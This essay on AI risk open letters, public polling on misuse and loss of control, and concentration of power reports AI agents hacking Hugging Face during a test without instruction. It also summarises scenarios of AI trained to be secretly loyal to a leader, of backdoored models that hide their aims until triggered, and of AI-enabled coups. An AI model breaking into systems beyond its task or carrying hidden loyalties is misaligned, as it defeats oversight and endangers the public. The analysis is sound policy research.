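Company heads and famous scientists rarely fill in surveys, but they sign open letters. The first influential one, in March 2023, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, asks whether to let machines flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth", automate away all jobs and put control of civilisation at risk. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing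 the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. In October, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on building AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

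In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed We Must Act Now, an 88-word statement (The Next Web, *200 economists just admitted they can't see*). Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published Pacing the Frontier (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went further and called for slower progress now (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

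| Statement | Dangers mentioned | Request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter (2023) | propaganda, job loss, loss of control | six-month pause in training |
| Center for AI Safety (2023) | extinction | make it a global priority |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, unemployment, human rights violations, loss of control | international agreement by the end of 2026 |
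| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | disempowerment, lost freedoms, loss of control, national security, extinction | conditional ban |
| We Must Act Now (2026) | job loss | study the economics, build institutions |
| Pacing the Frontier (2026) | loss of control | tools for slowing automated AI development |
| We Must Pace the Frontier (2026) | loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | slower progress, outside evaluators, coordination |

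Loss of control appears in five of the seven letters, more than any of the other four risks. Misuse appears clearly in only two, although the Delphi panel chose it most often as a top concern. This may be because most of the letters are about how fast companies should build AI, or whether they should build it at all. Loss of control is a more direct reason to slow down than criminal misuse, which better safeguards might prevent.

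None of the seven plainly warns that AI could let a small group rule everyone else, even though power centralization came second among the Delphi panel's top concerns. The Statement on Superintelligence comes closest by mentioning lost freedoms, and no head of a leading AI company signed it. Organisers who want company signatures have an obvious reason to leave the subject out, since the companies are among those that might gain the power. Lack of space could be another reason. Semafor reports that Amodei, in a 19,000-word essay in January, warned of autocratic states using AI for repression, as well as AI seizing power and individuals making bioweapons.

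Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees have also signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They signed it after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, following the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology for either purpose.

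Value corruption is missing from all the statements, unless the "manipulation" in the Red Lines text counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is much longer than a letter, covers most of the risks, with chapters on cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy, but none on concentration of power. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps experts nominated by many governments to sign the same document.

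### Whether vagueness wins signatures

Some advocates think more people will sign a statement if it leaves the remedy open. The letter Pacing the Frontier seems to be an example. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but doesn't specify the tools or when to use them. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, calls one of its phrases "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thinks many fewer people would have signed if it had used the word "stop".

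Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted a blunter text, complained that the letter's phrase "address emerging risks" has two meanings. A casual reader will think of AI agents that break out of secure test environments, while some signatories have in mind machines that replace humanity. People with quite different fears can therefore sign the same letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies.

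The economists' statement is an even clearer case of agreement that doesn't extend to a policy. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award and have argued for years about whether AI threatens humanity, both signed it. So did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement asks for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026), but leaves open nearly every question about which ones. Lichtenberg (2026) describes it as an admission that the profession doesn't know what lies ahead, and its organiser, Anton Korinek, said "we are driving in the fog". That uncertainty may be a good reason to ask for preparation.

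Specific letters have also drawn many signatures, so vagueness doesn't simply attract more people. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* puts the 2023 pause letter at over 30,000 signatures, and the Statement on Superintelligence passed 100,000, though anyone could sign either. The two employee letters are a better comparison. Pacing the Frontier had 549 signatures on the evening of its launch, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, according to figures that thezvi quotes. The letter on military AI, which made a specific demand, drew nearly a thousand from the same two companies. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Pacing the Frontier went on collecting names.

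How vague a statement is seems to affect who signs it more than how many people do. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction but not the pause letter, which would have stopped their own work. The Statement on Superintelligence is short and specific. Its signatories span a wide political range, including Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, but they don't include the company heads who would have to comply. Leaving the remedy open matters most for winning over the people it would burden.

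About 4 percent of the employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed Pacing the Frontier by that first evening, from nearly 10 percent at Anthropic to about 2 percent at Google. Many of the others may never have seen the letter, so they can't be counted as opponents, but it doesn't show what most AI workers think. It also appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies, which surely helped it gain signatures.

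Agreement narrowed when Amodei detailed his plan. His first step was for companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk replied only that "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably does not count as support for any policy. The second step was for companies in democracies to agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei accepts that some of this is legally difficult and would need government help. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, which drew opposition from Washington and Chinese state media.

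In November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei presents five elements as a minimum, but thezvi still considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". So even people who share the fear and want slower progress can disagree about how much safety the remedy must provide.

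Some legislators are worried too. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe from models "going rogue."

### Leaders who reject the warnings

LeCun is the best-known scientist among those who think the warnings are exaggerated. He argues that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will gradually make more advanced systems safe, as they did with jet engines. His signature on the economists' statement is consistent with this view, because a technology can radically change the labour market without threatening human survival.

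This view deserves some weight. In the forecasting tournaments, people with good prediction records often gave much lower odds of disaster than specialists did, and nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented event against past cases. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks "doomerism" peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though he also thinks the world is closer to real danger now than it was then. But LeCun's argument about human-level intelligence answers fears of extinction better than fears of misuse, because a system doesn't need to match people at everything to help someone attack a power grid.

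Other leaders put competition with China first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". Some Democrats share this priority, including Josh Gottheimer, a moderate in the House, who wants the country to keep building the infrastructure that lets it lead.

The reasoning describes a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same idea to the companies. They might all be better off if they all slowed down, but a company that slows alone falls behind without removing the danger, because its rivals build the same systems anyway. A country that falls behind could be defeated militarily. Supporters of pacing accept most of this. The employees' letter mentions the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone,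 and Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports so that a slowdown doesn't let China get ahead.

The main disagreement is over whether a deal with China is possible and whether each side could check that the other was keeping it. Alberto reports that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly, which gives the pessimists some support. A proposal that some Americans see as surrender and some Chinese commentators see as containment will be hard to negotiate, even if both governments fear the same accident.

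A third group thinks that talk of catastrophe serves the companies that already lead. Warnings make a product sound powerful, and safety rules with high fixed costs are easier for a rich company to meet than for a small one. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a stock market listing, according to Outlook India. Alberto reports, but does not endorse, the view that the essay was marketing for the sale. Amodei mentions accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

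The dispute over open models, which anyone can download and modify, lends some support to this suspicion. In July 2026 a group of technology companies and others published a letter in support of such models. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign. Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on open models, but warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A crackdown might well reduce misuse, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals.

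Motive alone doesn't show whether a warning is true, and people with no shares to sell have given similar warnings. Only 4 percent of the Delphi panellists who named a type of employer worked at frontier companies, yet the panel still put weapons and cyberattacks at the top of its concerns. It is harder to dismiss the critics' narrower claim that companies selling AI, when they help choose the remedy, are likely to favour one that they can afford and their competitors can't. So a legislator could accept the warning about misuse and still want someone else to write the rules.

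## Catastrophic misuse and how it differs from loss of control

The Delphi panel chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern more often than any other risk, and the American public seems to share this concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. The comparison depends on the two dangers being distinct, but some real cases are hard to classify.

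### Telling the two apart

Catastrophic misuse is the use of AI to deliberately harm a great many people, where the AI provides something the attacker would otherwise have struggled to get. The AI system does what the attacker wants, whereas in a loss of control it acts against the wishes of the people in charge.

Pollsters can explain this distinction to the public in plain language. In an August 2025 questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) first described "bad actors" using AI to take down energy grids or seize military weapons systems. It then separately described highly autonomous programs that humans cannot control and that cause massive harm.

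An AI agent told to pass a hacking test may break into another firm's computers along the way, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This is a malfunction rather than misuse because nobody wanted the break-in, even though a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime. It falls short of a full loss of control if the operators can still shut the agent down and undo the damage, but a malfunction of this kind could become one.

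If criminals steal a model and use it to plan attacks, the developer has lost control of the model, but this is still misuse because the model is doing what its new users ask. Better obedience training would not have prevented it. An obedient model is more useful to a criminal than an unreliable one, so progress against loss of control can make misuse worse unless someone also restricts what users may ask for.

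Some events would be both misuse and loss of control. A gang intending only extortion might release an agent that copies itself from one computer to the next and demands ransoms, then find that it is shutting down hospitals and that they can't stop it.

A government that uses AI to cut power to an enemy's cities deliberately causes mass harm, so it meets the definition of catastrophic misuse, but many of its own citizens might call the attack self-defence. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that a large portion of Americans think other countries could use AI models to harm humans. People may agree more easily about foreign attackers than about what their own armed forces should be allowed to do.

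### Why misuse should unite people

An advocate who expects broad consensus on misuse can give four reasons:

1. Everyone already condemns the harm.
2. There is an identifiable wrongdoer.
3. Institutions against such weapons already exist.
4. Preventing the harm costs most people little.

The evidence for universal condemnation is good. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American adults in early April, 76 percent said that publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to give instructions for making weapons, and 7 percent said they should. That is just above the 75 percent at which, according to De Sio and Franklin, an issue starts to work like a shared goal. Even more, 86 percent, opposed instructions for making illegal drugs. "Weapons" includes nerve gas, but also hunting rifles and homemade guns, which many Americans see nothing wrong with, so a question about biological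 weapons would probably have drawn more opposition.

People can condemn a harm without worrying about it. Another survey from the same week, YouGov's *AI* (2026), asked 1,099 American adults how concerned they were that AI would lead to various outcomes. Each respondent saw ten outcomes chosen at random from a list of fifteen, so about 730 people rated each one. The survey asked everyone a separate question about the end of the human race.

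| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% | 15% | 13% |
| Facilitation of criminal activities | 39% | 30% | 13% | 18% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% | 38% | 18% |

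Weapons ranked twelfth and crime fourteenth of the fifteen listed outcomes by the share of people who were very concerned. These are the two outcomes closest to misuse. Most people worry about them and few dismiss them, but the worry is less intense than it is for deepfakes or the loss of privacy. Action against misuse seems to have almost no opponents, which helps in passing a law, but there may not be many voters who would punish a politician for failing to pass one.

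This ranking seems to conflict with the CBS poll, where misuse worried more people than AI acting on its own. The polls probably differ because CBS described both dangers as harm to people, while YouGov's closest item to loss of control was a "decline of human oversight", which could describe a bank that lets software reject loan applications. When both dangers involve someone getting hurt, the one with a human attacker worries more people.

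Agreement between the parties is less certain. According to CBS News, views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". But in the September YouGov poll, which began the day CBS finished polling, far more Democrats than Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Independents, at 45 percent, were closer to the Democrats. Both results could be right, since the parties differ more over how serious the risks are than over which ones worry them. Without party figures for the CBS question on misuse, we can't tell whether the parties share that fear equally.

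CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Some of the fear of misuse may therefore be part of a general dislike of AI, and it could fade if the job losses don't happen.

### Who is to blame

A terrorist is clearly to blame for an attack, but if the terrorist used a chatbot, there is also the question of whether the company that built it should share the blame. YouGov asked who should be legally responsible when someone uses an AI system to create harmful content.

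| Content | Company | User | Both | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libel or defamation | 18% | 25% | 49% | 8% |
| Encouragement to self-harm | 23% | 19% | 51% | 8% |

These harms are much smaller than a terrorist attack, but the responses suggest that most people don't excuse a toolmaker just because someone else did wrong. About half the respondents blamed both parties. Including those who blamed only the company, roughly two-thirds would hold it responsible for libel and about three-quarters for encouraging self-harm.

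Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults by an American advocacy group, comes closer to catastrophic misuse. 59 percent thought that people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers or deployers liable. Another 20 percent thought Congress should shield AI companies from lawsuits over unintended harm, even though the question used help with a biological or chemical weapon as its example. That example makes shielding companies sound terrible, so the poll probably overstates support for liability in general.

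An identifiable wrongdoer helps people agree that something bad has happened, but also gives AI companies an argument against regulation. Like the makers of many dangerous products, they can say that the law should punish the criminal rather than restrict the product. In cyberattacks, the wrongdoer may not be identifiable in practice, because attackers route their work through other people's machines and governments deny involvement.

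### What existing institutions can do

Most countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Legislators can therefore present rules against AI-assisted weapons as extensions of promises their countries have already made. Risks such as value corruption lack this advantage because no treaty or agency covers them.

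The institutions are uneven, however. The chemical treaty has a permanent body with inspectors, but the biological one has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. Governments wrote both treaties mainly to restrain states, and the treaties reach private groups like Aum Shinrikyo only through each country's own laws and police. Authorities can count stocks of a chemical or license the laboratories that hold a pathogen, but advice from an AI chatbot leaves them much less to inspect.

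International rules against cyberattacks are even weaker. Many countries cooperate against cybercrime, but no treaty bans cyber weapons, and several governments that want to stop hackers also employ skilled hackers. Of the two main kinds of catastrophic misuse, the biological kind has a much stronger existing consensus against it.

### What prevention would cost

The public appears willing to accept a lot of restriction. In the Demand Progress poll, whose question included a trade-off, 54 percent preferred more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress", and 23 percent preferred faster progress with less oversight. YouGov found that 54 percent would not allow public AI tools to provide even medical information short of a diagnosis, although 30 percent had used AI for health advice themselves. Some people evidently support restrictions without considering what they would lose.

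But CBS found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the country had to develop it faster than China and expected it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. They preferred to slow it down and to have companies and government share the job of managing it. A narrow rule against helping with weapons fits these views better than one that holds back the whole technology.

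Many narrow measures place little burden on most people. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails loses nothing if it refuses to help with nerve gas, and few people will ever notice whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. The burden falls on particular groups, such as biologists whose legitimate questions resemble suspicious ones, or security researchers who need to write attack code to test defences.

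Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can change the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer can't see how they use it or withdraw it later. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can monitor requests, suspend accounts and fix a weakness once someone finds it. In the dispute over open-weight models, this difference in control is a strong argument for keeping weights private if the model could seriously help someone kill thousands of people.

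Defenders of open models have several replies. Outside scientists can study an open model and find faults that its developer missed. Hospitals can run one without sending patient records to an outside company, and poorer countries can build on one without depending on a foreign supplier. Restricting access also leaves fewer people in control of the most powerful systems, which makes concentration of power more likely. Defenders can also ask how much an open model helps a criminal beyond what textbooks and search engines already offer, since a restriction removes only that extra help.

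Whether to restrict open models depends on what a given model can do, so neither side can settle the question in general. A ban on every open model would have large downsides and add little safety, as most can't do anything catastrophic. Letting developers release any model would eventually be reckless if capabilities keep improving. The plausible policy is a capability threshold above which developers must restrict access, but people who agree completely about bioterrorism can still disagree about where to set the threshold and who measures whether a model exceeds it.

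Chatbot refusals and checks on DNA orders impose little burden, but preventing the misuse of open-weight models imposes more. A legislator looking for broad agreement would do well to start with the less burdensome measures. The others would burden a small group of well-informed people who have reason to organise against them, while the voters who would benefit are mostly focused on other issues.

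### How solid the evidence of danger is

People who agree that an attack would be terrible may still disagree about whether AI makes one more likely. The best direct test in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues. It tested large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, because they already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Written tests don't measure hands-on skill, or show whether a beginner would know what to ask and could follow the answers through a long procedure.

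Hong and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with or without LLMs. Both groups could use the internet, so the trial measured what LLMs add to ordinary searching. The researchers registered their plans in advance, fixed their statistical analysis before learning who was in which group, and had independent judges assess the results. These precautions make it hard to pick a convenient result afterwards.

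About four people in the group with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the roughly equal-sized group without them. Although the models had beaten experts on written tests, they did not make beginners competent at laboratory work.

The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because so few people succeeded in either group that chance matters a great deal. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 7 or 8 percentage points, so the result is consistent with LLMs having doubled the success rate or lowered it. The group with LLMs did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though those differences could also be due to chance. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who might need help with only one difficult step.

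The novices also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The trial is good evidence against the claim that chatbots had put biological weapons within anyone's reach by mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about how much a model released in late 2026 could help a beginner.

Tests of cyberattacks resemble the real world much more closely, because the attacker works on a computer in both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the weaknesses in real software, and reports that criminals and state-backed hackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents got into the company's systems without anyone telling them to. But defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses first, and the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders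 will gain more. Even many successful attacks would not necessarily add up to a catastrophe.

AI companies provide a third kind of evidence through their danger thresholds, the levels of biological or cyber ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. One example is a model being able to give a novice serious help with a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

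Saying that a company "could not rule out" a danger is a much weaker finding than showing that the danger exists. A company can sensibly add safeguards on that basis, even if a trial found no measurable gain for novices, just as an airline grounds a plane before it knows that a part is faulty. The thresholds therefore show that developers take the danger seriously enough to spend money on it, but they don't measure its size. Each company also writes its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, so sceptics can suspect it of exaggerating the danger and others can suspect it of playing the danger down to avoid a delay.

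The evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks is stronger than the evidence for AI-assisted bioterrorism, but the moral and legal consensus against biological weapons is stronger than the consensus against cyberattacks. Advocates who group the two as "misuse" gain some support from both the evidence and the consensus. A careful opponent will separate them and ask for proof that AI helps people build biological weapons, and so far there is little evidence that it does.

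### How wording changes agreement about loss of control

In the table of YouGov's results, agreement about loss of control depends heavily on how the risk is described. Eighty percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight, and 45 percent about the end of the human race. The shares who were very concerned were 57 and 18 percent. The questions came from the same survey and used the same scale, so differences between pollsters or a change in the news can't explain a gap this large.

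It probably has two causes. Extinction is a far worse outcome, and people reasonably think it less likely. Oversight can also decline in mundane ways that people have already experienced, such as when an automated system denies an insurance claim and leaves nobody to appeal to. Respondents who ticked "very concerned" about oversight may have had that in mind, so an advocate who quotes the 80 percent as fear of rogue AI is overstating the result.

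Doubt about AI's future abilities explains less of the gap than one might expect. In the same survey, 54 percent thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so, while 27 percent thought this unlikely. A majority takes seriously an assumption behind many warnings about extinction, yet only a minority is concerned about extinction. Some people must expect very capable AI to remain controllable or harmless.

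Questions about goals draw the widest agreement. In the AP-NORC poll, which the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also covers, eight in ten wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Another YouGov result suggests that this preference is strong. When asked whom they trusted more with decisions about deadly force, 53 percent of respondents chose military leaders, 3 percent chose the military's AI systems, 16 percent trusted both equally, and the rest were not sure.

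The wording of CBS's question about AI models acting on their own to harm people is between the mild and apocalyptic versions. It doesn't specify the scale of the harm, but a majority of respondents were still worried.

A law requiring that people be able to supervise and shut down AI systems could therefore attract voters who think talk of extinction is silly. The same voters might not support a halt to the most advanced research, because a halt makes sense only if the worst outcomes are reasonably likely. "Human control" has wide support partly because the phrase covers both policies. Polls that describe each policy separately, along with its drawbacks, would show how much of that support remains.

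### Whether existential warnings distract from present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction make it harder to reach agreement on other AI risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a well-known version of this view from an editorial in *Nature*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." If the public and legislators can attend to only so many dangers, the time they spend on rogue machines leaves less for fraud or biased software.

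*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That is true, but the critics are making a claim about what happens in practice, which only evidence can settle.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used survey experiments to test the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe make people less worried about present harms. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects or its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the warnings raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms.

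This counts against the idea that each person has a fixed supply of worry. But an experiment of this kind measures reactions soon after people read something, so it can't show what years of headlines would do. It also leaves out institutions, where attention really is scarce. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation that funds research on extinction has less left for research on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same point about funding and regulators' attention, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms harder to see.

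Another version of the criticism is the suspicion that talk of extinction serves the AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps this would require: the warnings would have to increase hype and investment, and the hype would then have to draw effort away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the warnings. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms, but it doubts that existential warnings made those executives prominent.

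The experiments are mildly encouraging for agreement among the public. Someone campaigning against AI-assisted bioterrorism has no evident reason to fear that warnings about loss of control will make voters care less about bioterrorism. But legislators have to choose which bill to take up first, and no comparable experiment has tested how existential warnings affect that choice.

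## Concentration of power

Measures against misuse often leave the strongest AI systems with a few companies or a government, and some people fear those companies and governments as much as they fear terrorists. But "concentration of power" can refer to several developments, and someone who fears one may not mind another, or may even want it.

### Four meanings of the phrase

The most familiar meaning of "concentration of power" is economic. A few companies could come to sell most of the world's AI, and their owners could collect much of the income that now goes to workers. In the extreme case, human labour would lose its value, and people without capital would form what some writers call a "permanent underclass".

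The phrase can also refer to a seizure of political power. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to take control of a country, then get rid of the courts and elections that normally restrain them.

A third possibility is that one state gains power over the others. Many people object to this only when the state is not their own. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a world dominated by China under its current regime would not be free, and that the United States and its allies should keep their lead. People in Beijing can make the same argument for a Chinese lead.

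Power could also pass from people to automated institutions. Companies, ministries and courts would rely more and more on AI until no person really controlled them. This risk overlaps with loss of control.

One kind of concentration can lead to another. A company that dominates the economy could afford a private army of robots, and a coup in the country with the best AI could give its leaders power over the rest of the world.

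### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to carry out a dictator's orders and officials have to run the government, and if enough of them refuse, the dictator falls. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in roughly four steps:

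1. Armies and governments replace people with AI systems for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival country.
2. Someone makes sure that these systems obey them personally, either openly or in secret.
3. The same person or group gets much stronger AI than anyone who might resist.
4. They order the systems to take over, and the systems don't refuse, warn the press or resign.

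AI systems could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during an international crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots would follow an illegal order.

Secret loyalty is more likely to start inside an AI company. The company's head could tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successor. By the time an army tests the systems it is buying, the hidden loyalty may be several generations old. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, but Forethought considers this deception basic and currently easy to detect.

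A plotter with exclusive access to very strong AI might not need loyal robots, because they could hack into the army's autonomous weapons, or design and build new ones without any workers who might report the plot. They wouldn't have to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

A leader could also use AI to weaken democracy from within, even without robots. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. With enough AI officials, a president could investigate every political opponent for every minor tax error. Barak calls this a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", after the American tax authority.

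All these scenarios depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and political strategy, and most of the military scenarios also assume widespread autonomous weapons. Replacing tax officials would require much less advanced technology, so erosion from within could start earlier than a coup carried out with robots.

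The third step probably needs the most defending. As long as several companies have AI of similar strength, auditors can use one company's systems to look for hidden loyalties in another's. Forethought accepts that detection will improve, but expects rising costs and automated research to leave fewer leading projects, perhaps with a long lead over the rest. So whether coups become much easier depends heavily on whether one project gets far ahead of the others.

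### Losing power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. States need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices, which has given governments a reason to educate them and let them vote.

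If AI did most of the work, a government could live off taxes on AI companies. It would then resemble states that live off oil, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Protest would also lose force, because strikes do little harm when the economy doesn't depend on the strikers' work.

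Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment has no leader and no moment when the law is broken. Each step, such as making a tax office faster or an army cheaper, may be legal and useful in itself. Making every AI system do exactly what its user asks would not be enough to prevent it, because users themselves have reasons to hand more decisions to AI.

Barak is more confident about democracy. He thinks a permanent underclass couldn't last in a country that stays democratic, because voters in economic pain would force the government to respond. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the vote has depended on the state's need for its citizens. Norway is some evidence for Barak's view, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs workers and soldiers, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that needs neither.

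Taxing AI companies and paying the money to citizens would keep people out of poverty, but it might make the problem worse, because people would rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them. Rules that keep humans in charge of important decisions cost money, so countries that skip them may grow richer and stronger than those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

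### Agreement until someone names the culprit

In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters conducted on 24 and 25 November 2025, 78 percent said that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. Answers to the poll's other questions differed more by party.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | 81% | 74% | 7 points |
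| More worried that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 71% | 62% | 9 points |
| States should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 57% | 47% | 10 points |
| A ban on state AI laws should stay out of the defence bill (after hearing each party's argument) | 65% | 32% | 33 points |
| More worried that the government will regulate business in general too little than too much | 65% | 25% | 40 points |
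| Democrats should refuse to support a defence bill that contains the ban | 71% | 18% | 53 points |

The usual dispute over regulation doesn't seem to carry over to AI. Sixty-two percent of Republicans worried that the government would regulate AI too little, even though 61 percent worried that it would regulate business too much.

Respondents split along party lines when asked about a real fight in Congress, where Republicans wanted to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill and Democrats opposed it. The party labels probably explain much of the larger gap, because asking people what Democrats should do is partly asking which side they are on. They probably don't explain all of it, because these questions also involved military funding.

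The 78 percent figure should also be discounted somewhat. Respondents could say that the companies had too much influence or not enough, but not that they had about the right amount. Demand Progress (2025) had led a coalition of more than 250 groups against the ban, so it had a stake in the result.

A media poll without that stake found similar suspicion of the companies. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May 2026. When asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities said the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities said they wanted to advance science or make tasks easier. These answers are about motives, so they don't measure fear of a takeover.

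Trust in government seems to depend more on who is governing. Two-thirds in the CBS poll doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, but Republicans were divided, probably because their own party held the presidency. In a survey commissioned in December 2025 by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 61 percent of voters thought those companies had too much influence in Washington (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). The full results, in *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (Tech Oversight Project, 2026), show that 36 percent had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, while 55 percent had little or none.

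Widening the target from technology companies to the rich in general also divides people. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,265 Americans whether things in the country are "rigged for the elite", with big corporations and the wealthy playing by their own rules. Among 2024 voters, 88 percent of Kamala Harris's supporters agreed, compared with 41 percent of Trump's. This fits the 30-point party gap on AI and inequality in the ABC News poll.

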